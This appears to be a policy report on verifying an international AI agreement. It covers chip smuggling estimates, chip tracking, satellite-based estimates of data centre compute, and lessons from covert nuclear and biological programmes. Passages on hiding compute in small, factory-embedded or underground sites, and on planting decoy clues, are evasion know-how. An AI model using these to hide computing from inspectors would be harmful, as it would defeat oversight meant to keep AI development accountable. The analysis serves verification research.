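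Industry representatives have disagreed about whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. This makes it harder to believe that tracking is infeasible, at least when customers cooperate.

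Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking would not work at scale, partly because chips sit inside servers within complicated networks. Even a correct location would not identify the user, since a Chinese company can rent a chip in Singapore, but knowing the country is still useful for a count by territory.

The Act would do little about the chips already in China. The March version covers chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. It apparently would not cover a chip that stays in its current data centre. A smuggler would also have no reason to report a transfer.

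### How investigators uncovered Supermicro and Megaspeed

The two largest known cases involve about 130,000 chips, more than 80% of the chips in Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling cases.

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of servers. Epoch AI estimates that these contained about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, for a total of 141,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The main warning sign was the size of the orders from the buyer, a front company. BIS put shipments to that company on hold long before the charges became public. Even so, prosecutors say that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025 alone.

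It is uncertain how many chips reached China. Epoch AI reads the indictment as implying that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did, and it models a range from half to all. The allegations have not been proved in court.

The Megaspeed case took longer. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring found suspicious activity, according to a joint statement published by the Department of Justice (2026). Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean officials.

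Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that the company's own suspicions began when Megaspeed refused to let Nvidia staff inspect servers that were still in boxes (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). Nvidia later counted about 50,000 fewer chips than Megaspeed had imported. Megaspeed and Nvidia deny wrongdoing, and the criminal investigation was still open in November 2026.

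Communication between the government and the seller was slow. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that Commerce began investigating at least four months before it asked for Nvidia's records, and that Nvidia says it never received a formal warning about Megaspeed. An agreement that gave investigators immediate access to sales records could shorten this delay. But the records would have shown only that Megaspeed had bought the chips, and someone would still have had to count them to find the shortfall.

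Investigators are still finding large cases. In October 2026 prosecutors accused the owner of a California company of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). If those servers were worth about $31,000 per chip, the average in the Supermicro case, they would contain nearly 10,000 chips.

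### How many chips the controls missed

Known smuggling cases are only part of the total, so researchers have to estimate the rest. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000. It multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sold.

The range is wide because sales per seller are very uncertain. Journalists found between 70 and 100 distributors advertising restricted chips in 2024. Some sold dozens of chips a month, while others described single orders of hundreds or thousands. Epoch AI, which reused much of the CNAS method, uses a range of 204 to 12,000 chips per seller per year.

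Epoch AI extended the estimate through 2025 and added a second method. For this method, Epoch started with the roughly 157,000 chips allegedly diverted and reduced that number to allow for false or exaggerated allegations. It then scaled the result up, assuming that only about a quarter of diversion had come to light. That fraction is based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. For the same cases, a fraction of 10% would imply eight times as much smuggling as a fraction of 80%.

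The diversion method gave a median of about 530,000 H100e, and the resale method gave about 700,000. Epoch AI combined them into an overall estimate of 660,000. The two ranges overlap, but the methods are not fully independent because some cases supplied evidence for both. The table gives the estimates in physical chips, with 90% ranges in brackets. ChinaTalk's two-year total builds on the CNAS estimate for 2024.

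| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | n/a | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2025 | n/a | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Both years | n/a | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |

CSET's interview cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and 2025. This is probably Epoch AI's figure of 466,000, rounded down, so it should not count as separate confirmation.

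If Epoch AI's median is right, the publicly alleged cases amount to about a third of the chips smuggled. Outsiders have located a far smaller share. The roughly 3,200 chips in the central bank filings are less than 1% of the median estimate. Police and intelligence agencies may know where many others are, but an indictment often establishes only that chips left the legal market.

A deal might achieve more than this record suggests, because BIS was trying to disrupt smuggling with limited staff and had no right to search Chinese data centres. CNAS suggested an inexpensive improvement, requiring companies to notify BIS whenever they export, re-export or transfer a controlled chip. Investigators would then know who was supposed to have each chip and could follow up when an owner failed to produce it.

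The known smuggling cases may also have been easier to detect than a state's secret purchases would be, because most of the smugglers were trying to make money. They had to advertise or deal with brokers, which gave journalists and investigators a way to find them. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips passed through such intermediaries. A state that bought chips for its own secret project could avoid the open market.

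China may already be running such purchases. Its Ministry of State Security set up a working group to help Chinese companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips, according to *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (November 2026), a report by the Indian news agency PTI published in Deccan Chronicle. The group reportedly also collects intelligence on the chip industry and its supply chains. If the report is right, a detection rate based on tax evaders and fraudulent companies could overstate the chance of detecting the chips that matter most to a deal.

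### Whether to track chips or search for buildings

Despite these gaps, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives three good reasons to follow chips before searching for secret data centres.

The first is that a state could divide a project among sites that are too small to stand out. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each would have 100,000 in total. Each site would need about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use, and hundreds of existing data centres have more power than that. Google has already trained its Gemini models across several data centres. Training over long distances is less efficient, but Scher and Thiergart think a state would pay 30% more to break an agreement unnoticed.

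More efficient chips make small sites even harder to find. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a site with the same computing power as a 6-megawatt site would need only about 1.5 megawatts three years later. This makes searches that rely on satellite images or electricity use less effective, but it doesn't affect records of chip sales.

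Their second reason is that chips are closer than data centres to what an agreement would regulate. In 2024, more than 80% of data centre electricity was used for work other than AI. Inspectors who searched every large data centre would spend most of their time in places with no AI chips, and some of those places would hold government secrets.

Fewer than 20 factories make the processors for AI chips, so inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it from there. Scher and Thiergart expect chip tracking to be more reliable than monitoring data centre construction, but they recommend doing both.

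The argument is strongest for chips still in the factory. For delivered chips, its strength depends on how they were sold. Nvidia and the server makers should have serial numbers for the chips they sold legally to Chinese customers, including about 1.5 million H20s. If China declared its chips, inspectors could compare the two lists and ask about each missing number. Specific missing serial numbers would be much better evidence than a gap between two national totals.

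Smuggled chips have serial numbers too, but their documented trail may end at a front company in another country. Investigators could try to identify them by elimination, listing the serial numbers not found in any data centre outside China. This would require a count of AI chips across much of the world, and the list would also include scrapped chips and clerical errors. Scher and Thiergart's plan for existing chips begins with declarations and physical inspections, so it needs the rival's cooperation from the start.

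Chips made in China are the hardest to trace. Huawei's serial numbers and sales records are in China, as are most of its customers, so individual chips cannot be traced through foreign customs data. Foreign-made parts used to leave some evidence abroad, but that did not stop diversion. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. TSMC, the most important factory in the supply chain, did not know, or failed to establish, who the real customer was.

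If a deal let inspectors into Chinese factories, they could register new chips there. Without that access, sales records cover a shrinking share of China's stock. Legal imports account for about 16% of the stock's computing performance, smuggled chips for 23%, and Chinese-made chips for 61%. These shares use the central estimates for China's acquisitions through 2026 and leave out new imports and smuggling this year.

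## Finding data centres and judging how many chips they hold

Chips with no useful sales record still need a building, electricity and cooling, and satellite images show much of the power and cooling equipment. Epoch AI uses these visible signs to search for AI data centres and publishes its method, so outsiders can follow each step from a rumour about a site to an estimate of the chips inside. The method suits sites that nobody is trying hard to hide.

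### From a rumour to a building

Epoch AI gets leads on data centres from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. A lead may name only a town or county. After reading about Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts searched images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings there by their resemblance to an Amazon data centre in Indiana. The team has also found sites by chance, including Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio that it came across while looking for a Meta site nearby.

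Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels ten metres wide, small enough to show when builders clear land or finish a roof. To count the fans on a cooling unit, analysts need commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the price of commercial images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at $15, covering all of China once would cost more than $140 million, so public researchers need leads on where to look.

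Analysts then look for cooling units, backup generators and a substation. Cooling units are boxes with fans on top, on the roof or beside the building. Backup generators stand in rows along the walls. The substation converts high-voltage power from the grid. In the United States it usually looks like a grey slab with metal structures on it, but in China it is often inside its own building. A warehouse may be the same size as a data centre and have the same pale, flat roof, but it has lorries and loading bays around its edges instead of this equipment.

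Permits can supply details that images don't show. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists the generators' number and size. Company announcements are less reliable. In April 2025 Khazna, a company building a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates, said its steel structures were complete, but the Federation of American Scientists found that the builders had not finished the foundations less than three weeks earlier.

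### From fans to chips

Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the capacity of the cooling equipment is a good clue to how much power the computers can draw. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to predict how much heat a unit can remove, based on its type, floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model estimated their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW). The cooling water flow listed in a permit works out at about 212 MW.

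Three formulas connect the cooling equipment to the chips:

computer power = cooling per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

site power = computer power × site overhead

chips = computer power ÷ power per installed chip

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. The site overhead adds the electricity for everything except the computers. Epoch AI normally sets it at 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and 1.4 for everyone else.

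Suppose a site can draw 100 MW. Dividing by 1.3 to account for site overhead leaves about 77 MW for the computers. An H100 alone draws 0.7 kilowatts (kW), or about 1.4 kW with its share of the server and network equipment, so the site can power about 55,000 H100s. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) put the power for 100,000 H100s at about 150 MW, or 1.5 kW each, which would lower the estimate to about 51,000.

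The estimate of site power is less certain than this arithmetic. Epoch AI says that real cooling capacity could be from half to double what its model predicts. If the 100 MW came from that model, the site could hold from 27,000 to 110,000 H100s.

In practice the errors have been smaller. The model's predictions have fallen between 77% and 118% of other estimates for the same sites, and Epoch AI thinks that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. That would narrow the range to between 39,000 and 77,000. But Epoch tuned the model using those same reference values, so it may do worse at an unfamiliar site. The estimate can also be far off if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

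### Why the type of chip matters

Satellite images do not show which chips are in a building. Partly for this reason, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that such images were of limited use for tracking computing power. To estimate which chips a building holds, Epoch AI works out which ones the owner could have bought a few months before it opened.

A wrong guess matters because some chips use far more electricity than others for the same performance. The table below shows the estimated computer power per H100e at four sites, and how many H100e 77 MW of computers would provide at each rate. The site figures come from Epoch AI's catalogue, including its entries for *Google Omaha*, *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* and *Huawei Horinger*. Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceX, is the largest AI data centre in the world.

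| Site | Chips | kW per H100e | H100e from 77 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, US | Nvidia | 0.84 | 91,000 |
| Google Omaha, US | Google's own | 1.2 | 65,000 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, China | Huawei Ascend | 1.8 | 43,000 |
| Huawei Horinger, China | Huawei Ascend | 2.1 | 37,000 |

An analyst who assumed that a Chinese building full of Ascends held H100s would overestimate its computing power by about 30% to 50%. A treaty partner would worry more about the opposite mistake, which is assuming that a building holds Ascends when it holds more efficient Nvidia chips. For example, the Chinese data centre company VNET has about 221 MW of computers at its Ulanqab campus. Epoch AI infers that they are Ascends with the performance of 123,000 H100s, but if they were Nvidia chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, they would have the performance of about 260,000 H100s.

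Chips also become more efficient over time. Epoch AI projects that by late 2028 the electrical power for Google's Omaha computers will grow by two-thirds, while their performance will grow four and a half times. An owner who replaces old chips with new ones can add a lot of computing power to a data centre with little visible change outside.

### Applying the method to a Huawei campus

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the number of chips at a large Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. The North zone has far fewer cooling towers than the others, so its buildings probably hold ordinary servers, which need much less power than AI servers in the same space. Four finished buildings in the other two zones have enough cooling for 286 MW of computers.

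Satellite images showed signs that three of the four buildings were operating by August 2026. One image shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have coloured "ghosts" because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment and the blades move in between. Epoch AI also reduces its estimates because a report put rack occupancy in the area at about 76%. This leaves 170 MW of computers with about 113,000 Ascend chips, equivalent in performance to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

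The fourth building was structurally complete in June, but Epoch AI does not expect it to operate until late December. An analyst who counted it as full this autumn would have added 23,000 H100e to the site, an error of 28%. At the VNET campus, Epoch assumes that each building starts running three months after completion. That assumption is reasonable for a company that wants to earn back its investment. A government might leave a building empty for longer, perhaps to make foreigners think it contained chips that were somewhere else.

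### What governments can add

Intelligence agencies can photograph a whole country repeatedly, presumably in finer detail than commercial images, instead of buying images of one site at a time. Radar satellites let them see at night and through cloud. After a tip-off, analysts can also check archived images from the construction period, which may show the layout of a hall before it had a roof.

Infrared images can help show whether a site is running. Scher and Thiergart point out that a busy data centre may stay at nearly the same temperature all day. The images must be sharp enough to separate one building from its neighbours. A thermal pixel from the Landsat satellites covers 100 by 100 metres, about five times the floor area of a building that could hold 10,000 H100s. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite from the British company SatVu, has 3.5-metre pixels. According to DataCentreNews UK,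 SatVu has said a future group of satellites could image a site up to 20 times a day.

Heat does not reveal what the computers are doing. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* describes an earlier SatVu image of a hot site in Texas that turned out to be a cryptocurrency mine. Measurements of heat or electricity show how much power a site uses, which is usually less than its capacity. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60% to 80% of capacity. A site that uses 100 MW on average could therefore hold 69,000 to 92,000 H100s, rather than the 55,000 implied by a capacity of 100 MW.

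An inspection could settle many of these questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes satellite and aerial images as especially useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

### How much the public surveys have found

Epoch AI's early database of chip clusters, which covered 10–20%, relied mainly on news and company disclosures. In November 2025 the group launched its satellite-based catalogue with 13 American sites, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. These sites held about 15% of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. By September 2026 the catalogue had 86 sites and covered 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 3 December Epoch put the catalogue's coverage at 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

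Coverage of China is much thinner. The early database missed nearly all the Nvidia chips designed for sale there. According to Epoch AI, it covered a larger share of Chinese computing as a whole, at 10–20% of the total estimated by the market research firm IDC. Only three of the 86 sites in the newer catalogue were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of public sources.

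Cottier and Bye searched China's main data centre regions and found only two sites, the VNET campus and a Huawei campus in Wuhu, that are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. If Wuhu has about 100,000 H100e, the three sites together have about 300,000. That is roughly a tenth of the 2.9 million H100e that China may hold by the end of this year.

Chinese-language documents mention many more sites but give less detail about each. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the nonprofit SCSP, identified 207 Chinese-owned AI data centres, 106 of them operating. A Chinese analyst had counted more than 250 built or under construction by mid-2024. Strider found capacity figures for 184 centres, including planned ones, totalling more than 750 exaflops, or 750 million trillion operations per second. That is about 380,000 H100e if the figures refer to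 8-bit operations and 760,000 if they refer to 16-bit operations, so the average centre would have only 2,000 to 4,000 H100e.

Intelligence agencies could know at least as much as public sources show. They can read the same news and buy the same images, then add what they learn from their own satellites, intercepted signals and informants. Some of the gaps in public coverage also reflect Epoch AI's choices. It looks first for the largest sites and generally leaves out those that opened before 2024, so a site may be missing from its catalogue because nobody at Epoch has looked for it. But outsiders can't tell how much more the agencies have found.

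### Small, disguised and underground sites

Small sites are hard to recognise even if nobody hides them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, which it equates with 10,000 H100e. A 10 MW data centre could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it would need an unusual amount of cooling equipment. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100e can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100e fit inside a 12-metre container.

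The 10 MW limit comes from a single experiment, in which Joshua Clymer's image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Searching a whole country would be harder, because a classifier that checked a million buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them would give analysts 10,000 false leads.

The limit also depends on the type of chip. Based on the figures in the table, a 10 MW site could hold about 9,000 H100e of recent Nvidia chips but only 3,700 H100e of Huawei's Ascends. Ascends are the hardest chips to follow through foreign trade records, but they need more power for the same computing performance, so satellites have a better chance of finding them. Smuggled Nvidia chips are easier to hide in a small building, though more of them leave traces in trade records.

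Some large sites are also difficult. Amazon's standard data centres can each hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

A computer hall inside a factory would be harder still to find. For example, a factory with its own 300 MW power station might contain a 30 MW hall, which could hold about 16,000 H100s. The factory would already have cooling equipment and might run day and night. The hall would add only 10% to its electricity use, and no utility company would have a record of the increase because the power station is on site. An infrared image might show that one part of the factory stays warm when production stops, but that would only be a reason to inspect it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively conceals its data centres, outsiders can't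 rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

An undersea data centre would be hard to find by its heat. Teague and colleagues calculate that even 200 MW of computers on the seabed would usually warm the surface by less than its natural variation. But construction would depend on a small number of ships, since only about 60 can lay submarine cables and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the necessary power cables. Large training runs also need frequent repairs by hand. They therefore think that satellites would probably catch the construction or the maintenance, and that a state would find it easier to use an ordinary industrial building or a mine.

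Scher and Thiergart note that governments already have geophysical methods for detecting underground construction. But an underground complex with a 100 MW power supply could hold 91,000 H100e of recent Nvidia chips or 37,000 H100e of Ascends, or it could be a command bunker with no AI chips. The power supply limits how many chips could run there, but a foreign government would need an inspector or an informant who had been inside to know whether there are any.

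## Detecting a project that is meant to stay secret

A satellite image may show that an underground site has a large power supply, but not what the power is for. The people who work there know, so intelligence agencies look for them, read their messages and trace what they buy. Agencies developed these methods largely to uncover secret weapons programmes, and the history of those searches gives a rough idea of how long a covert AI project might stay hidden from a rival.

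### Informants, defectors and whistleblowers

A human source can tell a foreign government what a building is for, how many chips it holds and who ordered it. Some sources are officials or engineers who stay in their jobs and report in secret. Defectors leave the country before they talk. Whistleblowers come forward without being recruited, out of conscience or for a reward.

People are the "leakiest part" of any security project, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak. The FBI checked the backgrounds of the project's staff, but the Soviet Union still obtained bomb designs from several people inside it, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

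A covert AI project would employ far fewer people. The 1.2-gigawatt Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, has a workforce of over 5,000, according to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*. At the same ratio, a hidden 100-megawatt site would need a little over 400, although a small site probably needs more people per megawatt. Many would be builders and electricians who were never told what the site was for, but even they could report that the building had far more cooling than a warehouse needs.

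Recruiting human sources in China is hard. The *New York Times* reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of the CIA's informants between 2010 and 2012. AI may make recruitment harder still, even as agencies come to depend more on human sources for their most useful evidence. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, points out that a security service could use AI to predict where foreign officers will operate. The article also predicts that AI will make technical spying cheap and flood analysts with disinformation, which would make human sources more important.

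Some proposed deals try to encourage informants. MIRI's draft treaty would protect researchers who report illegal work. Plan A would offer cash and legal amnesty to people who come forward about the last untraced chips, about 0.5% of sales (Hamamoto, *What Is AI 2040?*, 2026). These offers would probably work better on smugglers and private owners than on engineers at a military site, who would have to get themselves and their families out of the country to collect a reward safely.

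### Messages, money and missing experts

Agencies also intercept phone calls, emails and radio signals. Even when they can't read a message, they may be able to use records of who contacted whom to connect a remote site to a ministry or a chipmaker. Careful managers would keep the project's computers off the internet and restrict their staff's phones, but they would have more trouble imposing the same restrictions on construction firms, power companies and suppliers.

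Cyber-espionage can reach a secret project's chip suppliers. In 2014, newspapers citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden reported that the US National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's servers. Similar access today could reveal an undeclared customer receiving thousands of Huawei's Ascend chips. Few other methods would let a foreign government trace chips that Chinese firms make and sell in China. But Huawei has had twelve years to improve its security, and outsiders don't know whether US agencies still have any access.

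Payments leave records too, and software can search far more of them than people can. In 2019 the US Defense Intelligence Agency used AI to study the illegal trade in an opioid, mostly through internet and dark-web data. Fortune (2024) reports that the operation, called Sable Spear, found twice as many suspect companies and five times as many suspect people as human analysts had found alone. Unlike drug sellers, however, a military project that draws on a secret budget has no customers it must be visible to.

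Purchases of specialised equipment have exposed several nuclear programmes, which needed unusual steel, magnets and pumps from abroad. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and two months later Libya agreed to give up its programme. An AI project needs chips, fast network switches, cooling units and transformers, but most of these have innocent uses and China can make nearly all of them. Chinese buyers still leave some traces when they seek foreign chips. Most of the Chinese universities and institutes that C4ADS (2026) found buying restricted Nvidia chips had ties to the government and the defence industry.

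The disappearance of scarce experts can also reveal a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. An analyst today might notice that twenty specialists in large-scale AI training had left their companies without joining new ones. A halt in publishing alone would be a weaker clue than it was in 1942, because AI companies already keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons.

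### How clues combine

Each of these clues could have an innocent explanation, so analysts need a way to judge them together. They can start with a prior, which is the probability they would give to a covert project before seeing the new evidence. They then convert it to odds and multiply by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a covert project exists than if it does not:

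new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose analysts start with a 10% probability that a covert project exists, or odds of 1 to 9. An informant then describes a hidden computer hall, and the analysts judge such a report to be 20 times as likely if there is a covert project as if there isn't. The odds become 20 to 9, a probability of about 69%. A second report of the same quality from an independent source would raise the odds to 400 to 9, or about 98%.

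Finding nothing is also evidence that no project exists. Suppose a search would catch a covert project 80% of the time. The chance of finding nothing is then 20% if there is a project and 100% if there isn't. This gives a likelihood ratio of 0.2, which lowers a 10% prior probability of a project to about 2%.

Repeated searches add up in a similar way. If a project has a 20% chance of being detected each year, it has an 80% chance of going undetected that year. Its chance of going undetected for five years is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the chance of detection is 67%. Over ten years, the chance of detection rises to 89%.

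These calculations assume that the sources are independent and honest. If the second informant heard the story from the first, the probability should stay at 69%, but an analyst who didn't know that would put it at 98%. This mistake is easy to make because agencies often hide the identity of their sources from each other.

A rival can also plant clues. Suppose the informant's report had a 40% chance of appearing if there was a project and a 2% chance if there was not, which gives the likelihood ratio of 20. Now suppose the rival has a 10% chance of planting such a story when it has no project, perhaps to waste inspectors' time or to discredit later warnings. The chance of the report appearing without a project would then rise to about 12%, which would lower the likelihood ratio to about 3.4 and the probability of a project to 27%.

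False clues can do more damage by sending inspectors to the wrong place. If a decoy cut the chance that a search would find an existing secret project from 80% to 20%, finding nothing would lower the probability that there is one only from 10% to about 8%. Inspectors who didn't know about the decoy would still report about 2%.

A less obvious weakness of the yearly figures is that they are averages, and some projects may be much harder to detect than others. An average chance of 20% could mean that half of all possible projects have a 40% chance of detection each year and the better-hidden half have none. Searchers would then find 46% of projects within five years, compared with 67% if every project had a 20% chance, and they would never find more than half. Ten years without a detection would be much less reassuring if the most capable projects were also the ones that the methods can't detect.

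### How long earlier programmes stayed hidden

Real searches show how large these yearly chances might be. The table gives approximate dates for five cases in which a state did have something to hide. Natanz has two rows because Iran began researching uranium enrichment long before it started building there.

| Programme or site | Start | Exposure | Delay | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
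| Soviet biological weapons | 1973 | 1989 | 16 years | A senior scientist defected |
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | 1981 | 1991 | 10 years | A defector, then inspections after a lost war |
| Iran's enrichment programme, including research | 1985 | 2002 | 17 years | An exile group named the Natanz site |
| Natanz site alone | 2000 | 2002 | 2 years | The same announcement |
| Fordow, Iran | 2006 | 2009 | 3 years at most | Western intelligence, by methods still secret |
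| Syria's reactor | 2001 | 2007 | 6 years | Photographs from inside the building |

Iraq's case embarrassed the international inspectors most. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium with huge electromagnets. It did some of the work at Tuwaitha, a site that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited regularly. American intelligence agencies knew that Iraq wanted a bomb but missed this method. During the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition bombed one of the main plants without knowing what it was for. An Iraqi defector described the programme after the war, and inspectors then photographed lorries carrying the equipment away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. If Iraq had not lost the war, the programme might have stayed hidden for longer.

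Iran's Natanz plant became public in August 2002, when an exile group announced its location. It is still unclear how the group knew, and American agencies may have known earlier. Iran then built a smaller plant inside a mountain at Fordow and told the IAEA about it in September 2009, apparently after learning that Western agencies had found it. The American, British and French leaders announced it four days later. Their officials said they had watched the site for years, so detection took at most three years.

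In Syria, American analysts had noticed a large, isolated building but could not tell from above what it was. Israel reportedly obtained photographs from a Syrian official's computer that showed a reactor inside, similar to a North Korean design. Israel destroyed the building in September 2007. American officials later said they had high confidence that it had been a reactor but low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting its plutonium.

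The Soviet Union ran the largest of these programmes. It signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, and the next year it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that worked on them. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the truth, but the Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and some American scientists found that plausible for years. Firm evidence came only in 1989, when the Biopreparat scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. A commenter quoted in *AI 2040 Plan A Thread* sees the same danger for an AI deal, in which evidence could appear and "the people in charge can still explain it away".

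Iraq in 2003 shows the opposite error. The United States and its allies invaded partly because they believed that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons and was reviving its nuclear programme. Much of the evidence on mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. His claims appeared in about a hundred separate reports, and the Americans who relied on them had not been able to question him. Documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger were forged. Analysts also thought that aluminium tubes meant for rockets were for centrifuges.

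United Nations inspectors made more than 700 inspections in the months before the invasion and found no weapons stockpiles. By the arithmetic above, this should have lowered the estimated probability a good deal. Many officials instead took the lack of findings as proof that Iraq was good at hiding things. After the war, American investigators concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

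In the table, foreign governments or exiles exposed individual sites within about two to six years, but whole programmes stayed secret for ten to seventeen. Small early stages, in laboratories and offices, were much harder to find than big construction projects. The table omits any programme that nobody has discovered, so the typical delay may be longer than it suggests.

A state can hide a new facility even at a closely watched site. North Korea expelled inspectors from its Yongbyon nuclear complex in April 2009. In November 2010 it showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall there and told him it held 2,000 centrifuges. Outsiders had apparently not known about the hall.

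### How far the record applies to AI

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) explain that nuclear inspectors concentrate on the production of uranium and plutonium because it needs large plants or releases detectable material, whereas a small laboratory could assemble the weapon itself. Chips have a similar role in AI, since research on algorithms could take place in any office. The comparison is useful but fails in several ways.

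An AI project would need much more electricity than a centrifuge plant. Iran designed Fordow for about 3,000 centrifuges, which would probably have needed less than a megawatt, while 100,000 H100s need about 150 MW. This makes a large AI project easier to find than Fordow, at least if it takes power from the public grid. The building's appearance is less useful evidence, because a data centre looks much the same whether it trains a forbidden model or stores a bank's records, while a reactor has few innocent explanations. In this respect AI is closer to biological weapons than to nuclear ones, since a vaccine factory has many of the same tanks as a weapons plant.

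Nuclear work also leaves physical traces. In 2008 IAEA inspectors found uranium particles at the Syrian site, although Syria had already cleared the ruins and put up a new building. Chips leave no such residue, so if a state moved them before an inspection, inspectors might find only an empty hall with a large power supply.

The Soviet case suggests that a large staff does not make a decisive defection likely. Biopreparat employed about 30,000 people at its peak and ran for 16 years before one such defection, which amounts to at most 480,000 person-years of work. At the same rate, an AI project with 5,000 people would have about a 1% chance of a comparable defection each year. The true chance is probably somewhat higher, because Biopreparat began with a smaller staff and because leaving China today is easier than leaving the Soviet Union was. But each person would have to be about 100 times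 as likely to defect for the yearly chance to reach 65%.

Changes in the supply chain have made a secret project easier to hide. Iraq, Iran, Syria and Libya all depended on foreign suppliers or advisers, whom other governments could watch. The Soviet Union did not, and its programme lasted almost as long as Iran's. China is becoming similarly self-sufficient as it replaces Nvidia's chips with its own.

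The timing may differ too. Natanz, Fordow and the Syrian reactor were all new buildings, and foreign agencies could notice the construction. A state that had diverted chips before a deal could put them in existing buildings, so the most visible stage might be over before the other side started to look hard. But the state could not wait as long as the Soviet Union did, because its chips would become outdated and some would fail. A commenter on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* thinks most AI chips break after about five years. If so, the project would have to obtain replacements and risk exposure again.

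### Whether AI helps the hider or the searcher

AI could help both the states that hide secret projects and the states that look for them, which could change the lessons of the record. Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model of how technology affects both sides in the case of nuclear weapons. They score the technology that helps a state build a bomb in secret and the technology that helps others detect it, then subtract the second score from the first. For 2025, they score concealment at 20 and detection at 50, and the result of −30 favors detection.

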